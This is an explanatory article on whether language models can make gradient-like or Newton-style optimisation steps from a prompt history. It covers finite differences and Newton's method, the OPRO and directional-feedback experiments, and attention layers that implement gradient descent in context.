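# Can language models make gradient-like or Newton-style updates from a history of tried points?

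## What would a gradient-like or Newton-style step from a list of tried points look like?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers have also tried using these models as optimisers. In the simplest setting, someone lists in the prompt a few inputs to an unknown function, along with the function's value at each, and asks the model for an input with a better value. The list is the *history* and the model's answer is the *proposal*. The person evaluates the function at the proposal, adds the result to the history and asks again. The model never receives the function's formula or slope, and nobody retrains it between rounds.

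Mathematicians call this black-box optimisation, the search for a function's best point using only its values at tried points. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (Larson, Menickelly and Wild, 2019) traces the problem back to a search over six variables that Fermi and Metropolis ran on MANIAC, an early computer, and published in 1952.

On a smooth function, a *gradient-like step* moves in the direction where the function seems to fall fastest. A *Newton-style step* also estimates how the slope changes (the curvature), and uses both slope and curvature to set its direction and length. Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, raised the possibility that a language model does something similar internally when it reads a history of tried points. Judging that idea requires knowing what these steps look like and how they differ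 from other ways of finding a better point.

### What happens between prompt and proposal

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A number such as 2.35 may span several tokens. Each token enters the network as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A series of layers transforms these vectors, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. This computation is called a *forward pass*. For a longer answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so a proposal with several digits can take several forward passes. Training sets the *weights*, the numbers that determine what each layer does, and they stay fixed afterward. The vectors that the layers produce, called *activations*, differ from prompt to prompt.

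Information travels between positions in the text through *attention*. At each position the network forms a query vector and compares it with a key vector at that position and every earlier one. It turns the match scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to average a third set of vectors, the values:

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, with aⱼ proportional to exp(q·kⱼ / √m)

where q is the query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value at position j, and m is the length of the query. This is how tried points can affect a proposal: the position where the answer begins can gather a weighted mixture of the inputs and scores above it.

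*In-context learning* is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in the prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed. For example, if a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually respond with a French word, even without an instruction to translate. A history of tried points is the same kind of prompt, with numbers instead of words.

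*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) uses notation to contrast language models with classical optimisers. A classical optimiser updates a search state θₖ with each new value and computes its next point as q(θₖ). A language model has frozen weights θ and a growing context cₖ, and computes its next point as q(θ, cₖ). Anything the model learns about the function during a run has to enter through cₖ.

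### Slope, curvature and the standard methods

Suppose the aim is to make a smooth function f of one variable small. Its derivative f′(x) is the slope at x, and *gradient descent* moves against the slope:

next x = x − η f′(x)

The rate η is a positive number that the user picks. With several variables, the slope becomes the gradient ∇f, a vector with one slope per variable, and −∇f points in the direction of steepest fall. In his lecture slides *Computational statistics*, Denœux (2026) proves that a small enough step of this kind always improves the function, unless the gradient is zero. (He writes for maximisation, so his step has the opposite sign.) A very small η makes progress slow, so a common remedy is to start with a large step and halve it until the function improves.

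A history has no slopes in it, only values. A *finite difference* estimates the slope from two of them:

f′(x) ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h

The central difference, (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / (2h), uses a point on either side of x. With several variables, finite differences need at least one extra point per variable.

*Newton's method* brings in the second derivative f″, which measures curvature:

next x = x − f′(x) / f″(x)

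In lecture notes for a Princeton course, Ahmadi (2024) derives the formula by replacing f near x with the quadratic that has the same value, slope and curvature at x, then stepping to that quadratic's minimum. If f is itself quadratic with positive curvature, one step reaches its minimum. In several variables, the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, replaces f″, and the step becomes −H⁻¹∇f(x). The formula has no learning rate because the curvature sets the step length.

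Newton's method takes four steps from 3.0 to reach the maximum of Denœux's test function log(x)/(1 + x), near 3.59112, while repeatedly halving an interval takes nineteen steps to determine the first five decimals. But from a poor starting point Newton's steps may diverge, and where a function curves downwards, the same formula moves toward a maximum even if the goal is a minimum.

The *secant method* avoids second derivatives. It estimates curvature from the slopes at the current point x and the previous point p:

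next x = x − f′(x) · (x − p) / (f′(x) − f′(p))

A Newton-style step needs slopes and curvature. Someone who has only function values must estimate the slopes from differences between values, and the curvature from the difference between slopes, which takes at least three points.

Much of the research on language models uses two black-box optimisers for comparison, CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation. CMA-ES draws a batch of points from a Gaussian distribution, moves the centre towards the best of them, and adapts the distribution's width and shape. According to Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, adapting the shape on a bowl-shaped quadratic approximates the inverse Hessian, so the method can move in Newton-like directions without computing a gradient. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that includes its own uncertainty, then chooses the next point using an "acquisition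 function", which scores the expected benefit of trying each candidate (Frazier, 2018, *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*). *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) stresses that maximising this function takes negligible resources compared with a real experiment.

### Three tried points

Suppose a hidden function gives 10, 5 and 2 at x = 0, 1 and 2, and lower is better. The only parabola through these points is x² − 6x + 10, or (x − 3)² + 1. Its slope at x = 2 is −2 and its curvature is 2 everywhere. Three ways of choosing the next point each give a different one.

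| Rule | Working | Proposal | Value there, if the parabola is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small nudge from the best point | 2 + 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.81 |
| Gradient-like step, rate 0.1 | 2 − 0.1 × (−3) | 2.3 | 1.49 |
| Newton-style step | 2 − (−2)/2 | 3 | 1 |

The gradient-like row uses the finite difference between the last two points, (2 − 5)/1 = −3. This is steeper than the parabola's slope at 2 because it equals the slope at 1.5, halfway between the points. The secant method also depends on which points the differences are assigned to. Assigning the two differences, −5 and −3, to the midpoints 0.5 and 1.5 gives a curvature of 2 and a step to exactly 3. If they are mistakenly assigned to 1 and 2, the step leads to 3.5.

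All three proposals in the table beat the best value so far of 2. Improvement alone therefore doesn't show which rule the model followed, or whether it followed any.

Cruder procedures than Newton's method can also propose exactly 3, so that proposal is weaker evidence for Newton's method than it may seem. Continuing the pattern 0, 1, 2 gives 3, as does gradient descent with a rate of 1/3 instead of 0.1. A simplex method, which moves a small cluster of points by comparing their values, can give 3 as well. Larson and colleagues describe a version that reflects the worst point through the others. With the two points 1 and 2, the worse is 1, and reflecting it through 2 gives 3 without using slope or curvature.

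### Two variables, two directions

In one dimension, every sensible method moves in the same direction (right, in the example), and only the step length differs. The length is weak evidence of which method was used, because the user can choose any learning rate. With two variables, the direction also helps distinguish the methods.

Take f(x, y) = ½((x − 2)² + 25(y − 1)²), a long narrow valley with its lowest point at (2, 1), and start at (7, 2), where f = 25. The gradient there is (5, 25), so gradient descent moves along (−5, −25), almost straight down the steep side of the valley. The Hessian has 1 and 25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing each slope by its own curvature gives the Newton step (−5, −1), which ends exactly at the minimum. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is

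(5 × 5 + 25 × 1) / (√650 × √26) = 50/130 ≈ 0.385

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. This cosine corresponds to an angle of about 67 degrees, so a proposal from (7, 2) can hardly match both.

The example also shows how much curvature information helps. The best step along the gradient direction only lowers f from 25 to about 11.5. The rate of 0.1 that worked well in the three-point example overshoots here to (6.5, −0.5), where f has risen to 38.25.

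The gradient and Newton directions differ clearly only when the valley is narrow. In a round bowl, where curvature is equal in all directions, they are the same, so the angle of a step can't show which method it resembles.

There is a further difficulty in reading a rule off a single proposal. Denœux treats gradient and Newton steps as members of one family, which for minimisation reads

next x = x − α M⁻¹∇f(x)

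Setting M to the identity matrix gives gradient descent, and setting it to the Hessian gives Newton's method. Quasi-Newton methods such as BFGS, which estimate the Hessian from successive gradients, fall in between. But for any downhill direction, some positive definite M (a matrix with positive curvature in every direction) makes the formula produce it, so a single downhill proposal always fits some rule in the family. A convincing match has to hold across many histories with the rule fixed in advance.

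### What the history has to contain

Some steps require more points than the history contains. A linear model of a function of d variables has d + 1 unknown coefficients, a constant and one slope per variable, so it takes d + 1 points to determine them. A full quadratic also has a curvature for each variable and one for each pair of variables, so it takes (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 points. Larson and colleagues give both counts, as well as 2d + 1 for a quadratic without the terms that mix variables.

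| Variables | Points for a linear model | Quadratic without mixed terms | Full quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 10 | 11 | 21 | 66 |

A model given 20 points in ten dimensions could estimate the gradient fairly well, but it could not determine the full Hessian from those points alone.

Extra assumptions can make up for missing points. Michael Powell's solver NEWUOA uses 2d + 1 points by default. Among all the quadratics that fit them, it picks the one whose Hessian is closest to a reference matrix. A language model might likewise fill gaps with *prior knowledge*, meaning what it learned in training, for instance by guessing that the function is a familiar textbook one. It could therefore make a Newton-like proposal from a short history, but the proposal would depend partly on that guess.

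The points must also be in general position. For a linear model in two variables, the three points must not lie on one line. A quadratic has a stricter condition, since six points on a single circle or ellipse, or on a pair of lines, do not determine it, however precise their values are. This matters in practice because a language model chooses most of the points in its history. Redko and colleagues observed that language models often follow line-like search paths, and points along a line give no information about the slope across it.

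Then there is the spacing. A wide gap between points blurs the slope, since the function bends in between, while a narrow one magnifies any error in the values. Larson and colleagues bound the error of a one-sided finite difference by

½L·h + 2ε/h

where L is the largest curvature, ε the largest error in a value and h the gap. The bound is smallest at h = 2√(ε/L). Suppose the prompt in the three-point example rounded its values to two decimals, so that ε = 0.005 and L = 2. The best gap is then 0.1, with an error in the slope of at most 0.2. A gap of 1, as in the example, allows an error of 1.01, and the estimate of −3 was in fact off by 1.

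In *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software*, Ragonneau (2022) compared NEWUOA with BFGS and another gradient-based solver on 154 smooth test problems. Both gradient-based solvers estimated gradients by finite differences with a tiny default gap. With exact function values, BFGS solved over 90% of the problems and the other two solvers slightly fewer. After he added relative noise of about one part in a hundred million, both finite-difference solvers failed on most problems, while NEWUOA still solved more than 70%. Ragonneau points out that a gap chosen to suit the noise would have helped the finite-difference solvers. Similarly, a history of nearly identical points with rounded values may give a language model very little usable information about the slope.

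### Two things called implicit optimisation

*Implicit computation* is computation in a network's activations that never appears as text. Researchers use "implicit optimisation" for two different things a network might compute this way, and confusing them causes many of the problems in this subject.

One is fitting hidden weights to labelled examples. The prompt lists pairs (uᵢ, vᵢ) that follow some rule, say v = w·u for an unknown w, and ends with a new u whose v the network must predict. A network could do this by holding a provisional w in its activations and improving it from layer to layer, for example by

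w ← w − η Σᵢ (w·uᵢ − vᵢ) uᵢ

which is gradient descent on the squared error. Everything the formula needs is in the prompt. The quantity to minimise is the mismatch with the listed examples, and the network could compute its gradient exactly.

The other is proposing the next input to an unknown function. Here the unknown is x, the next point to try, and the quantity to minimise is f itself. The prompt contains the values of f at the points in the history but not its gradient, which the network can at best estimate.

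Each tried point and its value form a labelled example, so a network that can fit a model to examples could fit one to f and then propose the model's minimum. In the three-point example it would fit f ≈ a + bx + cx², find a = 10, b = −6 and c = 1, and propose −b/(2c) = 3. Larson and colleagues call optimisers that work this way model-based. As a safeguard, such methods usually look for the model's minimum only within a set distance of the current point, known as a trust region, and widen or narrow that region according to how well the model predicted the last result.

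The kind of step depends on what the network fits to the points, not on the algorithm it uses to do the fitting. If a network fitted the parabola's three coefficients by gradient descent, run for long enough, it would still propose 3, a Newton-style step. If it instead fitted a straight line to the three points with a Newton-type solver, it would propose a gradient-like step. The best-fitting line has a slope of −4 and no minimum, so the network would have to choose how far to move, and with a rate of 0.1 it would propose 2.4. A proof that transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) can fit linear models by a particular algorithm therefore doesn't show how they choose the next point. To take a Newton-style step, the network also has to find the minimum of the quadratic it fitted, which requires a division in one dimension and something like a matrix inversion in several.

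A language model's weights stay frozen during a run, so Redko and colleagues argue that it fits nothing specific to the task. This is right about the stored weights, but the network computes its activations afresh from the whole history at every forward pass, and they could in principle encode a slope or a curvature.

### Improving, matching, computing

Three claims about language models as optimisers are easy to run together, and each asks more of the evidence than the one before.

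The weakest test is whether proposals get better values as the history grows, and improve faster than a simple alternative such as random guessing. Checking this requires only the scores. Small changes to the best point would pass, and so would reflections of the worst point or a lucky guess about the function.

A stronger claim is that the proposed points match an update rule. This can be tested by altering the history and checking whether the proposals move as the rule predicts. If the middle value in the three-point example changes from 5 to 5.5, the parabola through the points becomes ½x² − 5x + 10, and its minimum, the Newton-style proposal, moves from 3 to 5. The gradient-like proposal at rate 0.1 moves only from 2.3 to 2.35. Continuing the pattern or reflecting the worse of the last two points still gives 3, so the altered history distinguishes both from a Newton-style step, which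 the original history could not do. Matching a rule does not guarantee improvement, either. A model that followed gradient descent at a rate of 0.1 from (7, 2) would make its score worse.

The strongest claim is that the network computes the rule. Proposals alone cannot establish this, because different computations can produce the same outputs. Researchers also need to find a quantity in the activations that tracks the estimated slope or curvature, and show that changing it directly shifts the proposals as the rule predicts. However, a model can carry out the rule in *written reasoning*, text it produces before the answer and can then read back. It may fit the parabola line by line and propose 3 for exactly the reason Newton's method gives, and no single forward pass would need to contain the whole calculation.

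## Where did the question come from, and what did the first test show?

OPRO ("Optimization by PROmpting") popularized the practice of showing a language model its own scored attempts and asking for a better one. Yang, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the method in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), mainly to find better wordings for prompts. But they began with a numerical problem much like the three-point example, and the method's failures on a harder one led to the first direct test of the Newton idea.

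### Fitting a line by prompting

The numerical problem was to fit a straight line with slope w and intercept b. The researchers picked a true line, generated 50 noisy data points with x running from 1 to 50, and asked a model for the pair (w, b) with the smallest error. They hid the data and the formula, since a model can often work out the answer directly from the formula. In the prompt, they listed up to 20 of the best pairs so far with their errors, from worst to best, for instance 10386334 for w = 18, b = 15, followed by 9204724 for w = 17, b = 18. They then asked for a new pair with a lower error than any on the list.

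Each run started from five random pairs between 10 and 20. At every step the researchers sent the same prompt eight times, scored the new pairs and added them to the history. They tried seven true lines, with five runs each. Three of the seven lines show the pattern.

| True (w, b) | text-bison (Google) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 14), inside the starting region | 5.8 steps, 40 pairs | 7.6 steps, 36 pairs | 4.0 steps, 17 pairs |
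| (25, 23), just outside | 19.6 steps, 104 pairs | 26.4 steps, 79 pairs | 12.2 steps, 44 pairs |
| (36, −1), far outside | 35.8 steps, 174 pairs | 45.4 steps, 142 pairs | 50.4 steps, 116 pairs |

Each count is the number of distinct pairs a model tried before it reached the answer, averaged over the runs. GPT-4 needed the fewest pairs for all seven lines. Yang and colleagues point out that the models tried fewer pairs than an exhaustive search would, and conclude that the models can compare the values and propose a direction of descent. All three were large commercial models, and OPRO later worked much less well with small ones.

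The results also allow a rough check against the two update rules. The squared error of a straight line is exactly quadratic in w and b, so six points in general position determine it. The history could hold that many after the first round, and an accurate Newton step would then have reached the answer in one step.

Gradient descent would have been far slower than the models. Moving w one unit from its best value adds about 43,000 to the error, while moving b one unit adds only 50. The error surface is a valley about 3,500 times more curved across its width than along its length, so gradient descent needs thousands of steps even with the best fixed learning rate. The models averaged between 4 and 50 steps, which is too few for plain gradient descent but more than accurate Newton steps would need.

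A simpler habit fits better, that of continuing a pattern in one variable, in whole numbers. When the history showed values falling from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models to propose (8, 4). The true answers were also whole numbers.

Some of the improvement also came from the program around the model, which took eight samples per step and kept only the best 20 pairs in the prompt. *Exploring the True Potential* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares this arrangement to an evolutionary algorithm, with the list of best solutions as the population and the model as the source of mutations. Even random mutations lead to progress in such an algorithm, because selection discards the bad ones.

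OPRO also improved solutions to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A route is an ordering of cities, so there is no slope to follow. All three models found the best route in all five ten-city problems. With 50 cities, GPT-4's routes were on average 11% longer than the best, compared with 133% for GPT-3.5 and 9.8% for a standard rule of thumb. The prompt included the cities' coordinates, so the models had more than the history to work with.

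### What the order and the scores contributed

Yang and colleagues ran ablations, changing or removing one part of the prompt at a time to see which parts mattered. They used OPRO's main task, where each "point" is an instruction such as "Let's solve the problem" and its value is the accuracy another model achieves with it. The test problems were school mathematics and questions about sports.

One ablation changed the order of past instructions. Listing them from worst to best gave better final accuracy and faster progress than listing them from best to worst or at random. The researchers suggest that text near the end of a prompt has more influence on the output, and that the model therefore imitates the last instructions most. A rule that used only the points and their values, as gradient descent and Newton's method do, would give the same answer whatever order the points were listed in.

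In another ablation, the prompt gave each accuracy to the nearest whole number, sorted the accuracies into 20 coarse bands, or left them out. Showing the scores helped. The version without scores still listed the instructions from worst to best, so the result suggests that the sizes of the scores carry some useful information beyond rank. The evidence is modest, with three repetitions per setting, and it concerns the wording of instructions. A model can use scores of 71 and 61 to decide which instruction to imitate without estimating a slope.

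The history as a whole clearly mattered. Yang and colleagues showed the model only the starting instruction and its score, and asked for 50 instructions at once. On the mathematics problems, none beat the starting instruction, which scored 64.4% on the training questions. OPRO's normal procedure reached 78.2% by its fifth step, after about 40 proposals.

### Where OPRO got stuck

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues list failures that all their models shared. The models stated function values they had not calculated correctly. They also repeated old pairs despite instructions not to, sometimes while claiming the new pair was different. Repetition must have been common in the regression runs too, because for the line furthest away, about 400 requests to GPT-4 over 50 steps produced only 116 distinct pairs.

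Runs also stalled at points that were not local minima, often when every pair in the history had the same wrong value of w or of b. The models then tended to keep changing only the other variable. Such points all lie on one line, so no method could have estimated the full gradient from them.

The failure that matters most for the Newton question involved the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long curved valley. The version used was

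f(x, y) = (20 − x)² + (y − x²)²

which has its minimum of 0 at (20, 400). The runs started from points with both coordinates between 10 and 20, and often got stuck around (0, 0). It is easy to see why the models went there. At (15, 15) the function is 44,125, and at (0, 0) it is only 400. From there, the way to the minimum follows the narrow valley floor.

But there are lower values near (0, 0). The slope there is −40 in x and 0 in y, so a gradient-like step goes right, and moving to (2, 0) lowers the value to 340. A Newton step from (0, 0) goes to (20, 0), where the value is 160,000, and a second Newton step reaches (20, 400). A model that could follow either rule accurately would not have stayed at (0, 0), although the tested model had little to estimate the slope from because most of the points in its history were far away.

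The example also shows that asking for improvement at every step can rule out Newton's method. OPRO prompted the model for a point with a lower value than any so far, but Newton's method passes through a point 400 times worse.

### A Newton step without curvature

Nie and colleagues (Allen Nie, Ching-An Cheng, Andrey Kolobov and Adith Swaminathan, working at Microsoft Research and Stanford) took up this failure in the summer of 2023. Their main interest was in what kind of feedback helps a language model optimise. The Newton idea takes up one short passage, which suggests that a model might find a direction by "implicitly computing finite differences" between its past inputs and their results. The passage carries the heading "LLM Might Implicitly Perform Newton's Method", and its formula, written here for a single variable x and a reward R, is

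∇R = lim (R(xₖ) − R(xₖ₊₁)) / Δxₖ, as Δxₖ → 0

This is a finite-difference slope, with the sign reversed if Δxₖ means the next input minus the current one. The formula has no second derivative, so it doesn't measure curvature or set the step length. A model that computed it would have enough information for a gradient-like step, but not for a Newton-style one.

The name may come from Newton's method for solving equations. To find where a function equals zero, that method moves from x to x − f(x)/f′(x), which requires the slope but not the curvature, and a finite difference can approximate the slope. Finding a minimum, however, requires solving f′(x) = 0, so the method divides f′(x) by f″(x) and needs the curvature as well.

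With two variables, two points are not enough to determine the full gradient, and fitting a full quadratic takes six. A run that starts from one point and makes ten proposals has six points after its fifth proposal, so at most the last five proposals could be full Newton steps based on the history alone.

Because of this mismatch, even a clear demonstration that a model computes this formula would be evidence for implicit gradient estimation but would not test Newton's method. Nie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether models make either kind of update, and drew only the practical lesson that an optimiser needs to keep a history.

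### Four functions and ten steps

The experiment used four textbook functions of two variables: Booth, McCormick, Rosenbrock and Six-Hump Camel. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 received a random starting point and its value, then had ten steps to make the value as small as possible. The prompt listed earlier inputs and values, with instructions to give the next pair of numbers without repeating an input. Each condition had ten trials.

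The baseline was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), or gradient descent with noisy gradients, at a small fixed learning rate that the researchers had tuned. SGD receives the true gradient at every step, which models working from the history alone do not, so a fair comparison has to use the runs in which the models got gradient feedback.

None of the four functions has its minimum at [0, 0]. In early trials, the researchers noticed that the models were quick to guess [0, 0] whatever the problem, which would look like perfect optimisation on a function with its minimum there.

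Leaving those functions out does not remove the whole advantage, because [0, 0] is still a very good point on some of the others. Six-Hump Camel has two lowest points, near (0.09, −0.71) and (−0.09, 0.71), and van Meegen's *camel6* gives its value there as −1.03. Its value is 0 at the origin and about 163 at a corner of the usual search area. *Test Problems in Optimization* (2010) gives the standard Rosenbrock function, which has its minimum of 0 at (1, 1). Its value is 1 at the origin and reaches the tens of thousands elsewhere. If Nie and colleagues used this standard version, their task was also much easier than the one OPRO failed on, where the minimum was far away at (20, 400).

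The researchers measured success by *regret*, the gap between a point's value and the best possible value. With J as the function, x* as its minimum and T as the number of steps:

simple regret = |J(x_T) − J(x*)|

cumulative regret = Σₜ |J(xₜ) − J(x*)|, summed over all T steps

Simple regret is the gap between the value of the final proposal and the lowest possible value, while cumulative regret is the sum of these gaps over all proposals. Suppose the lowest possible value is 1. A run that scores 5, 2 and 1 has a simple regret of 0 and a cumulative regret of 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. A run that scores 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 has a worse simple regret (0.2) but a better cumulative regret (0.9). Both measures use only the values of the proposals, so they don't show how the model chose its points.

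### Telling the model which way to go

Nie and colleagues use coffee to illustrate different kinds of feedback. "This coffee is too hot for me" is *directional feedback* because the listener learns which way to change the temperature. "The temperature is not quite right" is non-directional because the listener learns what to change but not in which direction. A listener given only a score out of ten learns neither.

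In the numerical tests, the directional feedback came from the function's true gradient. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark from the same group, includes this task and describes how its software calculates the gradient and puts it into words, taking into account how the input has just changed. The non-directional feedback identified which variable the model should change, based on a comparison of the two partial derivatives.

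The test also included *synthesised feedback*, for cases where no outside source can supply a direction. The same language model first wrote a one-sentence suggestion based on the history, and the optimising prompt then included that sentence. *The Importance of Directional Feedback* (2024) prints the full instructions for this step, which give sample suggestions such as "Increase x1 by 1.2" and "Make a larger change on x2".

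GPT-4 made proposals from the history alone that gradually lowered the function's value, while GPT-3.5 often failed to find the minimum. Gradient feedback helped both models, making their final points about as good as SGD's. SGD is a weak baseline on a function like Rosenbrock. Near the minimum of the standard version, gradient descent becomes unstable at any fixed learning rate above about 0.002, so ten steps at a stable rate hardly move along the valley.

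The synthesised suggestions helped less than true gradients but clearly more than no feedback. This result matters more to the Newton question than Nie and colleagues suggest. A suggestion written from the history contains no new measurements of the function, so if the model had already been estimating the slope well internally, stating a direction in words first should have helped little. It did help, so the model was probably not using all the information in the history when it answered directly. The extra step also gave the model more computation and a set of sample suggestions to copy from, and either could account for part of the gain.

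With feedback, GPT-4's final point was further from the optimum than GPT-3.5's, contrary to the general pattern. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the models choosing their own step sizes and having only ten steps. The ban on repeating an input may also have contributed, because a model that reaches the minimum at step seven has to leave it, and simple regret is calculated only from the point tried at step ten.

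The same researchers also used feedback to improve prompts for writing poems with a set number of syllables per line. They report steady improvement over ten rounds, but their program kept a new prompt only if it scored at least as well as the old one, so the score could not fall whatever the model proposed. The numerical tests had no such filter, so GPT-4's progress on them is better evidence of the model's own ability.

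### From better points to Newton's method

Nie and colleagues ask "Can an LLM Implicitly Perform Newton's Method" and examine the question using plotted search paths on two functions, Rosenbrock and Six-Hump Camel. They observe that the models have "a rough sense of direction" and that GPT-4 improves without any explicit gradient computation. They conclude that a language model can be asked to improve on a history of observations. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the model implicitly performs Newton's method.

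To connect the paths to Newton's method, someone would have to compute the gradient and Newton steps at each point and compare them with what the model did. Nie and colleagues report no such comparison. Booth, one of their own functions, would have suited it well. Jamil and Yang (2013), in *A Literature Survey of Benchmark Functions For Global Optimization Problems*, give its formula as

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + 2x₂ − 7)² + (2x₁ + x₂ − 5)²

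with the minimum at (1, 3). It is an exact quadratic, so a Newton step reaches the minimum from anywhere. At (5, 1) the gradient is (24, 12), and a gradient-like step lowers both variables. The Newton step is (−4, +2), which lowers x₁ and *raises* x₂. Given enough earlier points for a model to estimate the curvature, the sign of a single change would separate the two rules. On Rosenbrock and Six-Hump Camel, whose curvature varies from place to place, such a clean prediction is harder to get.

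Another difficulty is that the test functions are well known. The researchers took all four from Simon Fraser University's public library, *Optimization Test Problems*, and the functions also appear in many textbooks and code examples. The prompt hid which function was being used, but a model trained on such material may have learned that the answers to these exercises tend to be small round numbers. The minima of Booth and the standard Rosenbrock function, at (1, 3) and (1, 1), fit that pattern. Redko and colleagues later reduced this problem by building hidden functions from random combinations of simpler ones.

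The test did not include a run with scrambled scores, which would have helped separate prior knowledge from search. Shuffling the values among the points in the history should hurt a model that relies on them but make little difference to one that mostly guesses likely answers. Shifting each function so that its minimum falls somewhere unexpected would test the same thing. Huang and colleagues found that language models adapt poorly to shifted problems and are weak at handling decimal numbers and vectors with several components.

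The experiment therefore supports only the weakest of the three claims, that proposals can improve as the history grows, and only for GPT-4 on a few small, familiar problems. It gives some reason to think GPT-4 did this better than GPT-3.5. It doesn't favor Newton's method as an explanation over gradient descent, a habit of continuing patterns, or a good first guess followed by small adjustments. Because it tested 2023 models that had to give the next point almost immediately, it provides little evidence about what current models can do, especially when they can calculate first.

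## Can attention layers carry out gradient descent inside one forward pass?

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights with which a single attention layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent. The step fits hidden weights to labelled examples, which is the first of the two kinds of implicit optimisation described earlier. All the work in this section is of that kind, and it uses small transformers on synthetic regression or classification problems rather than ordinary text.

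A construction like this proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Researchers have studied whether it does by proving theorems about training and by inspecting trained models.

### From a gradient step to an attention layer

The construction uses *linear self-attention*, which leaves out the softmax, the part of ordinary attention that turns match scores into positive weights that sum to one. A linear layer multiplies each value by its raw match score and adds up the results:

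output = Σᵢ valueᵢ (keyᵢ · query)

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) gives the usual reasons for simplifying to linear attention: it is sufficient for regression tasks and makes the mathematics manageable.

Suppose the prompt contains N labelled examples (uᵢ, vᵢ) and a new input u* without a label. The mean squared loss of a linear model with weights w is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·uᵢ − vᵢ)²

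and its gradient is (1/N) Σᵢ (w·uᵢ − vᵢ)uᵢ. At w = 0 only the labels remain in the bracket, so one gradient step from zero at rate η gives

w₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ vᵢuᵢ

The prediction for the new input is then

w₁·u* = (η/N) Σᵢ vᵢ(uᵢ·u*)

This has the same form as linear attention. The labels are the values, the example inputs are the keys, the new input is the query, and η/N scales the total. The layer computes the prediction without computing w₁ explicitly.

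To build this into a layer, von Oswald and colleagues put each example into one token (u, v), where u is the input and v is the label. The new input becomes the token (u*, 0). They set the matrices as follows, where I is the identity matrix, W₀ holds the starting weights (zero here) and a semicolon separates rows.

| Matrix | Blocks | Effect on a token (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Key and query | (I, 0; 0, 0) | Keeps the input and drops the label |
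| Value | (0, 0; W₀, −I) | Puts W₀u − v in the label part |
| Output | (η/N) I | Multiplies the result by η/N |

An attention layer adds its output to the token it started from, so the new input's label part changes from 0 to −w₁·u*. Flipping its sign at the end gives the prediction.

The minus sign matters when layers are stacked, because the first layer also changes every example's label from vᵢ to vᵢ − w₁·uᵢ, the error left after the first step. A second layer with the same matrices takes a gradient step from zero on these errors, which amounts to a second step on the original labels. The sum has to leave out the new input's own token, because after the first layer its label part holds a prediction instead of a label.

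Take two examples with inputs 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 4, so that the true weight is 2. Let the rate be 0.2 and the new input 3. In the first layer, the match scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the prediction is (0.2/2) × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The correct answer is 6. Further layers get closer to it:

| Layers | Label of first example | Label of second example | Label part of new input | Weight so far | Prediction |
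|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −5.625 | 1.875 | 5.625 |

The loss has a curvature of 2.5, the average of 1² and 2², so each step at rate 0.2 removes half the remaining error. A rate of 0.4, or 1/2.5, would reach the true weight in one step, as Newton's method does. But the rate is part of the layer's fixed weights, so it cannot adjust to the curvature of each prompt.

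### Fitting a function and searching it

The three tried points from the first section show how this kind of gradient step differs from a gradient-like step on the hidden function. As labelled examples, the points are inputs 0, 1 and 2 with labels 10, 5 and 2. One step from a weight of zero gives a weight of η × (0 × 10 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2)/3 = 3η, which is positive. The fitted line rises even though the function falls, because a line without an intercept must pass through the origin.

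Adding an intercept solves this only slowly. At a rate of 0.2, the fitted slope doesn't turn negative until the seventh step. A network that used the slope after one or two layers to choose its next point would move in the wrong direction, even if it had carried out gradient descent perfectly. With enough layers the fit becomes good, but the network would still have to choose the next input.

### What training found

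Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training leads to the constructed weights by training a single linear attention layer on random regression problems. Each prompt had ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs and noiseless labels from a random linear rule. Training rewarded only accurate predictions for one further input. The researchers compared the trained layer with one gradient step from zero, using the learning rate that worked best on average over 10,000 problems.

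On new problems, the trained layer and the gradient step had the same average loss and made almost identical predictions. Their predictions also changed in nearly the same way with the new input, which for a linear model means the fitted weights w were nearly the same.

The learned matrices also matched the construction after a correction for scale. The scale is arbitrary because doubling one matrix product and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. A layer with the average of the learned and constructed weights performed as well as either. These results are much stronger evidence than matching predictions alone.

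The match also held outside the training conditions. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. Both diverged when applied repeatedly, but both lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps when each step was scaled down to 0.75 of its size. A layer trained on a very small fixed set of problems failed to match gradient descent, while one trained on more than 2,048 problems matched it almost perfectly.

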